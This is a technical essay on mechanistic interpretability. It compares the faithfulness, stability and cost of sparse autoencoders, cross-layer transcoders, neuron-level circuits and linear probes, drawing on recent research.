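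Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss when a specific concept never occurs without a general one. They also produced it in a small SAE trained on artificial data. The general concept appeared in 25% of the inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The feature for the general concept did not activate when the specific one was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases.

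In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most words starting with "s" but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the first feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the first letter. When they asked the model for the word's first letter, switching off the "short" feature had a far larger effect than switching off any other feature. The effect vanished when they first removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction.

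Absorption can therefore make an attribution graph misleading even if every edge is correct. A graph for this prompt could show a strong edge from the feature labeled "short" to the letter S, with nothing in the label to indicate that the feature also carries spelling information. A researcher who looked only for the "starts with S" feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not used the concept. The same mistake would be more serious if someone relied on a deception feature to detect deception.

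Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, had some absorption. The rate was higher in larger and sparser SAEs, so training a larger dictionary to reduce reconstruction error can make absorption worse. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one specific feature clearly takes its place.

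One proposed remedy is the Matryoshka SAE. Training requires a small group of features to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. The small groups have to cover general concepts because they have too few features for specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues expect a solution to require some hierarchy of this kind.

### Another seed, another dictionary

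A dictionary's training starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. If features existed in the model independently of the dictionary, two dictionaries trained with different seeds should contain mostly the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

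Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE was almost unrelated. SAEs trained with different seeds shared fewer features when their dictionaries were larger and more when they were trained for longer. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than those with TopK.

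Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and on average a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared in either almost all of the other SAEs or almost none. They compared only decoder vectors and used dictionaries of 16,384 features, both of which make matches more likely.

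The features that almost always reappeared also contributed the most to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some of these stable features from the reconstruction did much more damage to both than removing four times as many unstable ones, which activate less often. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings, or pieces of words, 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

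Even the unstable features are not just noise. As a group, they cover much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, but each SAE divides it differently. For example, one SAE might describe a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

Both sets describe the same space, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none would count as shared.

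Groups can still share a dictionary by using the same trained weights, as they do with Gemma Scope. Feature 6,510 then means the same thing to everyone, and its label remains valid. If someone trains a replacement dictionary from a new seed, many labels no longer apply. For an SAE like the one for Llama 3 8B, matching the old features to the new ones would carry over about 30% of the labels, and the remaining features would need new labels. Continuing to train the old dictionary, as McDougall and colleagues did for chat models, is likely to preserve more labels.

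If a dictionary has no feature for a concept, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because training with another seed might have produced one. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling the features of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and training briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but F grows with the number of seeds. Four extra training runs for the Gemma-2-2B CLT would cost $2,520, at $630 each. If each graph saved an hour of a researcher's time at $60, it would take 42 graphs to recover that cost. Nobody has yet reported whether pooling works for CLTs, whose features would have to match at every layer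 they write to.

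## Whether an answer describes the model or its replacement

An attribution graph describes how a replacement model computes an output. It explains the original model only if both models compute the output by the same steps, a property Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. A replacement model can have low reconstruction error and few error nodes without being mechanistically faithful.

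### Same outputs, same activations, same steps

A transcoder with the right outputs may still compute them differently from the original model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting a list, where many algorithms give the same result, so the result doesn't reveal which one was used. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes matching outputs as a behavioural criterion, which can't distinguish between two mechanisms that give the same outputs in every test.

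Transcoder training is stricter than this because it compares the output of every MLP, not just the final prediction. Olah argues that this limits how much the two mechanisms can differ. Two sorting programs required to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. But according to Ameisen and colleagues, even a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on all its training data might have learned a different function from the original, and so make large errors on unfamiliar text.

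Suppose an MLP writes the direction for "French" whenever it reads French words, and every French passage in the training text also contains accented letters. A transcoder feature that responds to accents would reconstruct the MLP's output perfectly. An attribution graph would then trace "French" back to the accents, even though the model didn't use them.

A faithful replacement also has to respond to changes as the original does. Changing an activation in the same way in both models should have the same effects on later activations and on the output. For a local replacement model, this is the only informative comparison, since everything else matches by construction.

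Olah points out that SAEs carry less of this risk. If an SAE reconstructs an activation well from understandable features, its description of that activation is valid, even if awkward. A transcoder's account of a computation can be wrong even when its features are easy to understand and its error is low. Olah writes that when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders in 2024, he underestimated how radical the change was.

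### A feature for an example the model never memorised

Olah demonstrated the problem on a layer whose mechanism he knew exactly. The layer takes the absolute value of each number in a list, which needs two ReLU neurons per number:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovered the layer's neurons almost exactly. Olah then replaced about 5% of the examples with a single repeated one, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The new transcoder learned a feature that was active on p and wrote p:

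p · ReLU(s(p·x) − b)

where training sets the numbers s and b. The original layer has no such unit and treats p like any other input. The transcoder learned it because one active feature costs less under the sparsity penalty than three. Its ordinary features for the first three numbers also changed, so that they were no longer active on p.

A hand-built transcoder shows how this affects other inputs. One feature writes p with strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). The feature for the first number is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and the second and third numbers have matching features.

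| First three numbers | Original output | Transcoder output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If the training data rarely contains two of these numbers without the third, the failure in the last row hardly affects the average error.

The transcoder's outputs match the original layer's on p, but its mechanism differs. The two have different Jacobians, the matrices of rates at which each output changes with each input. In the original layer, the first output depends only on the first input. In the transcoder, raising any of the first three inputs raises all three outputs, so an attribution would assign each output two causes that it doesn't have in the original layer.

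Olah found that these features formed only when the data contained a repeated example and training rewarded sparsity, and that their strength depended on the product of the repetition and the sparsity pressure. Real transcoders meet both conditions, because they are trained to be sparse on text that contains many copies of licences, slogans and legal notices. The language model may also memorise such passages, and a feature for a memorised passage is correct. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases using reconstruction error. Olah presents these findings as preliminary, to be treated like early results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

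### Evidence from real transcoders

Researchers can also compare Jacobians on real models. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of MLPs and transcoders on Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of the agreement came from features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron in the MLP. With only the other features, the similarity was about 0.05.

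Sparsity alone keeps the value low, so 0.3 does not mean that the transcoder is 30% faithful. With k active features, a transcoder's Jacobian can cover at most k independent directions. If an MLP's Jacobian had 2,500 equally strong directions, the best possible transcoder with 25 active features would score √(25/2,500) = 0.1. Real Jacobians are probably concentrated in fewer directions, so the maximum is higher but still below 1. The gap between the two groups of features is harder to attribute to sparsity. It suggests that many features help to reconstruct the output without following the MLP's computation. However, Jacobians only describe very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the same features predict the effects of larger ones.

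Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, found that the Jacobian match on the 18-layer model seemed to get worse as transcoders grew. They also reconsider the account in which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers with a lookup table, using features such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". They describe this account as accurate in some sense but missing key structure in the model, since other research suggests that transformers arrange numbers geometrically so that a simple transformation can add them. A transcoder can only represent the addition with a separate feature for each pair of digits, even though the model may have no such separate entries.

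### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

CLTs have a further way to be unfaithful, because a feature can write to layers far beyond the one it reads from. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates this on a small network with known weights. The network computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

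where each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. It has two MLP layers and works in two steps:

1. The first layer computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1). One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ.
2. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

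The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed every MLP output perfectly. The PLT for the second layer read e, f, g and h, as the real layer does. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT had no active features at the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four each activated for one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the final answer straight to the second layer. Another four activated for pairs that don't differ. A graph from this CLT would show the answer coming directly from the inputs, although the real network can't produce it without the second layer's neuron.

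The sparsity penalty encourages this because it depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joined vector has length √N, while the lengths for N separate features add up to N. For four layers, that is 2 instead of 4, and the tanh in the usual penalty reduces the shared feature's penalty further. The CLT needs active features at the first layer anyway, so having them write to later layers as well adds little to the penalty. The same reduction lets a CLT merge five copies of one concept into a single feature. The training loss has no term that distinguishes merging copies from skipping a step.

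In an online discussion of the result, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and proposed testing the network on values other than +1 and −1. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than correct prediction, because two circuits could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

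The Boolean task supports that reply. A shortcut built by hand from four units of the form

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

gives the same total as the two-step network for every input between −1 and 1, not only for the 16 in the training data. With more extreme inputs, the two can differ. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 3 and d = −3, the network gives 5 and the shortcut gives 6. But they differ on ordinary inputs too if someone sets e, f, g and h to zero, because this changes the network's answer and leaves the shortcut's as it was. The shortcut is good enough for predicting what the network will output on inputs in the normal range. It is useless to someone who wants to find the intermediate step and remove it.

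### Two explanations of a software licence

Evidence that this happens in language models is less direct. The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 Small with about 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers at every layer. They also made graphs with existing dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. In the CLT graphs, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from features in the first two layers, while in the PLT graphs they built up steadily with depth.

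Both results fit the theory that CLTs move computation into early layers. They would also appear if CLTs only merged repeated features, because each merged feature sits at the earliest layer where the concept occurs. The researchers acknowledge that a concept that persists through ten layers of the model can look the same as a shortcut past nine of them.

Their most specific case is the MIT License, a standard text for free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of features combine to produce this word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the second group, and its features for "sell" connect mostly to features in the first two layers. A researcher would conclude from the PLT graph that the model uses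 general grammar and adds a memorised correction, but from the CLT graph that it looks up a memorised text.

To test the verb features, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Suppressing the features in the original model changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence, so their effect on verb forms is not limited to one memorised text.

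This favours the PLT explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers note that nobody knows the true circuit, so the model might use a lookup table, and the PLTs might add an intermediate step that the model doesn't have. They also warn that a lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs but may be impossible for most language.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across layers and models. In PLTs, the features that resembled neurons were the faithful ones, so this suggests that a CLT's long-range connections are its less faithful part. But they did not measure those connections' faithfulness directly, and they call the finding preliminary.

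### Copenhagen and Denmark

The same question arises for the earlier Copenhagen prompt, where only the PLT graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other. Ameisen and colleagues call the CLT unfaithful here to the extent that the original model has this loop, but leave open whether it does.

A CLT's architecture lets it skip steps that the original model takes. In the original model, the MLP at layer 10 reads only the residual stream at layer 10, whereas a CLT feature can read at layer 1 and write directly to layer 10, skipping whatever carried the information between them. This is a fair summary if the layers in between only amplified "Copenhagen", but it leaves out a cause if "Denmark" helped to keep "Copenhagen" strong.

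An experiment on the original model could decide between the two. A researcher would remove the Denmark direction from the stream at a middle layer, let the later layers run, and measure how much they write in the Copenhagen direction. They should write less if the loop is real. If the CLT is right, the amount should stay the same, because the feature at layer 1 has already determined it. The two directions probably overlap, so the researcher should remove only the part of "Denmark" at right angles to "Copenhagen". Otherwise the experiment would weaken "Copenhagen" directly and seem to confirm the loop.

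### How well graphs predict the effects of changes

Ameisen and colleagues ran similar experiments on a larger scale. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how the features after it changed in the original model. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores was 0.72, where 1 means that the two rankings agree completely. Few pairs of features had a high influence score and no real effect, or the reverse. Influence scores were also better than direct edges or a feature's own value at predicting how much switching off the feature would change the model's output.

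These results support using influence scores to decide which features to study. A stricter test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The team made the same change to both models at one token, subtracted each model's activations in an unchanged run, and compared the resulting differences at each later layer. They used three kinds of change: altering an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, and adding a random direction.

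One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Even if the size of the effect were adjusted perfectly, a similarity of 0.8 would leave an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so nearly all the error at this layer comes from the effect's direction rather than its size.

The discrepancies grow with each additional layer. Errors in direction increase gradually, but errors in size can become catastrophic. The team suspect that frozen normalization causes the size errors, because the original model rescales the residual stream after a change and the local model doesn't.

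Larger dictionaries did not improve faithfulness. The largest CLTs were slightly less faithful on the direction of effects and had worse errors in their magnitude. Reconstruction error fell as the dictionaries grew, so a researcher who picks a dictionary by its reconstruction error may pick a less faithful one.

PLTs predicted the direction of a change's effects about as well as CLTs did. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over several layers. These averages therefore give no general reason to trust one kind of graph over the other when the two disagree, as they do about Copenhagen.

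All these tests kept attention patterns fixed in the original model too. When attention patterns are free to vary, changing one feature can also alter where later heads attend, so graphs probably predict the effects of such changes less well than they did in these tests.

### Why direct connections almost always pass

To test a particular explanation, a researcher changes a feature in the original model and checks whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. With a CLT, this takes some care. A feature may write to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model, the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. Adding both would count the effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

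1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature, a new value for it, and a range of layers.
3. At each layer in the range, adjust the saved MLP output by the change in what the feature writes there.
4. Hold these MLP outputs fixed, and let the original MLPs run as usual after the range, with the saved attention patterns.

The team point out that direct edges pass this test almost by construction. Suppose feature A has a value of 2 and a virtual weight of 0.6 to feature C. According to the graph, switching off A lowers the input to C by 1.2. The experiment measures C by applying the CLT's encoder to the changed stream, which multiplies the same decoder and encoder vectors used to compute the graph. If the range ends at the layer that C reads, the two results must agree.

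In the invented French example, suppressing the accents would switch off the transcoder's "French" feature and so confirm the edge between them, but the model's own MLP would still write "French". The mistake would become visible only when later features and the output failed to change. Suppose the graph shows that A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. Suppressing A will lower B whether or not the model works this way, so the effects on C and the word are the real test of the graph.

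Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse. They usually changed a whole supernode at once and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, so they used negative multiples of its original value. For the acronym "DAG", reversing the "say _A" supernode barely changed the output, and they had to set it to −5 times its original value to see an effect. They suspect their experiments capture each mechanism only in part. Such strong changes may also push the model into states it never reaches on real text.

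More exact predictions can fail. In the earlier example of 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 gave an answer ending in the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, which ends in the last digit of 6 + 6. The model answered 91 instead, and the team warn against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers.

Even a successful intervention may not identify the mechanism. The companion paper to *Circuit Tracing* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes, with features for a possible rhyme word active at the line break before the line that will use it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce this with open models and open CLTs. The researchers obtained an intervention curve of the same shape but found no features for the planned word at the line break. The same interventions also supported different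 conclusions depending on how the researchers searched for features. Comparing decoder vectors led to features close to the point where the model produces the word, while attribution led to planning features.

### Checking costs something on every query

Defenders of attribution graphs usually argue that the graphs can be useful without being entirely correct. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use them to generate hypotheses about specific mechanisms, which they then test on the original model. A graph that narrows millions of features to a few dozen candidates can save a lot of work, even if some of the candidates are wrong.

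An experiment can reject a false connection in the graph, but it won't reveal a step that the graph leaves out, such as the verb features in the licence, unless the researcher has another reason to look for it. Comparing a CLT graph with a PLT graph provides such a reason, but requires a second dictionary.

The defence also changes the economics. If v is the cost of checking one answer, then

average cost per checked query = F/N + q + v

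Like q, v doesn't fall as the number of queries grows. A researcher can measure a dictionary's average faithfulness once and quote it for every later graph, but can't tell from a correlation of 0.72 which connections in a particular graph are wrong.

The computing part of v is small. On a 50-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B, one intervention takes at most a forward pass, or about 2.6 × 10¹¹ operations. Testing ten supernodes over ten ranges of layers takes 100 passes, about 2% of the computation needed to make the graph.

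Most of v is the time a person takes to choose what to change, decide in advance what should happen, and interpret results that only partly agree. Under the earlier assumption that a graph of features saves an hour of reading compared with a graph of neurons, the CLT broke even after 22 to 280 graphs. Neurons are the model's own units, so a graph of neurons leaves less to check. If the extra checks for a graph of features take half an hour, the saving per graph halves and the break-even point doubles to between 44 and 560 graphs. If they take the whole hour, the CLT never breaks even on this measure.

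### Training for the same mechanism

A training method that produced faithful dictionaries would move some of this cost from v to F, where it can be spread over many queries. Olah's suggestion is to add a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Here J_MLP and J_TC are the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, and the penalty adds up the squared differences between their entries. Computing both matrices in full for every training example would be extremely expensive. Olah instead multiplies each by a random vector v and penalizes ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖², which has the same average up to a constant factor and is cheap to compute. (This v is a vector, unrelated to the cost of checking.)

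In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the feature for the repeated input, but the features for that input's three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah sees two difficulties with matching the Jacobian. First, a transcoder could do so using features that have large weights but are barely active. These would affect the rates of change but hardly affect the output. Second, a perfect match may be the wrong goal if the model uses superposition. When one concept is spread over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, the Jacobian contains one strong direction for that concept and nine weak ones from the others, and a sparse explanation should ignore the weak ones.

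Lindsey and colleagues changed the replacement instead of the penalty. Each unit in their sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT, applies a small matrix to the stream when active, whereas a transcoder feature always writes the same vector. On the 18-layer model, the MOLT's Jacobians matched the original's substantially better than those of a transcoder with the same number of active units, and the match was more stable as the dictionary grew. This comparison gives MOLTs an advantage, because one transform can act on up to 512 directions and still count as one unit. Transforms are also harder to interpret. Some had a recognisable function, but many connections ran through transforms that were active on words like "is" and had no clear role.

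For CLTs, the researchers behind the Boolean study propose two remedies that target skipped steps:

- **Add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors** instead of joining the vectors first. Writing to N layers then costs as much as N separate features. They consider this the most promising experiment but had not tried it. Someone who had tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed over the layers.
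- **Let each feature write only to the next few layers.** In an 80-layer model with a limit of five layers, this needs about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, so it would also make training much cheaper. Features could still skip steps within the five layers, and a concept that lasts longer would need several features again.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make faithfulness part of the training objective. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits the model's own weight matrices into many simple parts that add up to the original weights, instead of training a substitute for the MLPs. On any input, only a few parts should be necessary, and removing any combination of the others, fully or partly, should leave the output the same.

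The phrase "in any combination" matters because errors can cancel. Suppose two parts labeled unnecessary contribute +5 and −5 to a logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the unnecessary parts together would pass. But removing only one shifts the logit by 5. Checking every combination is impossible, since 100 parts allow about 10³⁰. An earlier version of the method removed random combinations during training. VPD instead searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most, and trains the parts so that removing those combinations changes it less.

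Bushnaq and colleagues report that their method achieves a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than PLTs or CLTs under standard training, and that its parts are about as interpretable. Transcoders trained end to end were more sensitive to differences between training and testing conditions. As a further check, the team used their understanding of the parts to edit the weights by hand, and this changed how the model predicts emotions as they intended. The model in these experiments has four layers and 67 million parameters, about one-fortieth the size of Gemma-2-2B.

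## Methods that divide the cost differently

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) requires a lot of work before the first query, and a person still has to read and check every graph. Other methods divide the work differently. A researcher can trace circuits through the model's own neurons, which requires no dictionary, or train a linear probe, a small classifier that detects one concept in the activations. A natural language autoencoder uses two additional language models to describe an activation in words.

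| Method | One-time cost | Cost per query | Questions it can answer | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | Training and feature labels | A graph, plus hours of reading and checking | How the MLPs contributed to one output | A trained stand-in |
| Neurons | Labels only | A graph, plus reading | The same | The model itself |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples of one concept | Almost nothing | Whether that concept is present | The model's activations |
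| Natural language autoencoder | Training two language models | Writing and reading a short text | What one activation contains | The model's activations, through a trained translator |

ITDA, the dictionary of stored activations described earlier, cuts the training cost of an SAE by about 99% but otherwise belongs with the dictionaries.

### Circuits made of neurons

Using neurons as units requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. Each neuron writes a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream, and these scaled vectors plus a constant add up to exactly the MLP's output. An attribution graph of neurons therefore needs error nodes only for the neurons a researcher leaves out.

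In 2025, using neurons directly still looked worse than training transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with a baseline of thresholded neurons, and the neurons did worse. They set every neuron below a chosen activation to zero, so a higher threshold left fewer active units, much as a stronger sparsity penalty does in a dictionary.

Arora, Wu and colleagues at Stanford and the research laboratory Transluce reached a more favourable result in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features. They choose the neurons for a circuit using gradient-based attribution, which estimates each neuron's effect on the output. In a test of subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are", a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. In prompts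 that name a city and ask for the capital of its state, small groups of neurons represented the step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer.

The two results are compatible because the teams chose their neurons differently. A threshold on activation keeps the neurons with the largest values, including those that have no effect on later layers. Suppose one neuron has a value of 10 and no effect on the answer, while another has a value of 0.5 and adds 2 to the correct answer's logit. The threshold removes the second neuron first, whereas attribution ranks it higher. The comparisons also differ in scope, since Ameisen and colleagues wanted units that describe the MLPs on text in general, whereas Arora and colleagues looked for the units behind particular tasks. Arora and colleagues' claim of equal sparsity is about SAEs, so it doesn't establish that neurons match a CLT.

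Using neurons also means giving up the exact edges that transcoders provide. In most recent language models, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen, a neuron's value is the product of two weighted sums of the stream, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function, so the contributions of earlier neurons don't simply add up. For example, ignoring the nonlinear function, if the two sums are 2 and 3, the neuron's value is 6. If an earlier neuron contributes 1 to each sum, removing it leaves 1 × 2 = 2, a drop of 4, but the gradient gives an estimated drop of 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 5. Edges between neurons are therefore approximate but describe the real model, while edges between transcoder features are exact only for the local replacement model.

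A graph of neurons takes about as much computation as a graph of features, so the case for using neurons as units depends mostly on whether people can understand them.

### One neuron, one main job

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons in large language models have one main function, and that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he co-wrote the 2020 study that made a "cat and car" neuron famous, and later started OpenAI's project to describe neurons automatically.

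That neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and is active on cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes, which also covers other cases. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* lists foxes' faces and pool tables among the things that activate the neuron, and a dobermann's face and a snail's shell among those that don't. These cases matter because anyone can invent a category broad enough to cover two unrelated objects, but a good description also has to predict which new images will activate the neuron and which won't.

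Cammarata attributes such neurons to recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one pattern early in training and then extends to related ones. Under superposition, the concepts in a neuron would be unrelated. One language-model neuron started with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron was active on "pr", on some encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

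The figures behind the general claim come from two audits:

| Model | What Cammarata counted | One main job or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 500 randomly chosen neurons | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | about 90% |

A pole is one side of a neuron, positive or negative. A neuron's value in Qwen3 is a product, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two sides can respond to different things. In an audit that Cammarata calls preliminary, about 7% of the poles had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A technical companion paper had not yet appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the essay.

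Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have a single function and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then only 0.9² = 81% of neurons have a single function at each pole. Those two functions may still be unrelated, which would make the neuron polysemantic in the older sense.

The 70% figure for GPT-2 XL is far higher than the 1.7% of the same model's neurons that Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. The gap is too large to be sampling error, which is about four percentage points for a random sample of 500. But the earlier project had GPT-4 describe each neuron and tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activations, which is a different criterion from having one main meaning. The rise therefore reflects both better tools and a changed definition of success, and the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B also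 involves a different model and a different unit.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. To see why the definition matters, suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on V shapes and 1 on an unrelated texture. If the texture is 50 times as common, the neuron's total output for the texture is five times its total for V shapes, so studying only its strongest activations would miss most of what it does.

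Cammarata has made one concession on the original example. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

Nanda also worries about completeness. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons in each of 64 layers, about 1.6 million in total, which form about 1.3 trillion pairs, too many to check by hand. But the objection applies equally to transcoder features, which also combine and are often more numerous, so it is no reason to prefer a dictionary.

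### What readable neurons would save

If Cammarata is right, labeling is the only one-time cost of studying a model's MLPs. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles. At the prices EleutherAI published in 2024, describing and checking them all would cost about $930 with GPT-4o mini or $19,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There would be no training run, no dead features, and no need to relabel after retraining with a new seed.

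The easier a CLT's features are to read than neurons, the sooner the CLT saves more effort than it took to train. If neurons turn out to be just as readable, the CLT would never save that much.

The audits measure how readable single neurons are, but a graph can be hard to read even if all its parts are clear. Suppose the model represents Texas with 30 neurons, each for a different aspect of the state, while a CLT has one Texas feature. Someone reading the neuron graph would have 30 correct labels but would still have to work out that they belong together. A direct test would be to give some researchers neuron graphs and others CLT graphs for the same prompts, then compare how long they take and how well they predict the effects of interventions. Until someone runs this test, Cammarata's figures weaken the argument for training transcoders but don't refute it.

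They also concern only MLPs. Goodfire has a strong interest in readable neurons, but its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, still expects researchers to need trained methods for the rest of the model. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable. He expects attention to need parameter decomposition, of which VPD is one version. For the residual stream, he favours a trained method in which a concept can take up several dimensions. A vision model's "rabbit" concept, for example, would have a small space of its own, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

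### Probes for one question at a time

A linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

where x is an activation from the model, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means that the concept is probably present. To train a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects harmful and harmless prompts, records the model's activations on them, and fits w and b so that the scores separate the two groups. An even simpler method sets w to the average activation on the harmful prompts minus the average on the harmless ones.

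Probes require negligible computation. For Gemma-2-2B, a probe on the residual stream has 2,305 learned parameters. Running the model on 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second on an H100 at the speed assumed earlier. Applying the probe adds about one millionth to the computation needed to process a token, so a developer can leave it running on all of a model's traffic.

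Most of the cost of a probe comes from labelling examples. If a person spends ten seconds labelling each of 1,000 prompts, at $60 an hour, the probe costs about $170. The estimated cost of a CLT for Gemma-2-2B would pay for between 8 and 100 probes, so five probes are the better choice for someone with five concepts to monitor. A dictionary becomes more attractive when there are thousands of concepts, or no list of them, provided its features detect concepts about as well as probes do.

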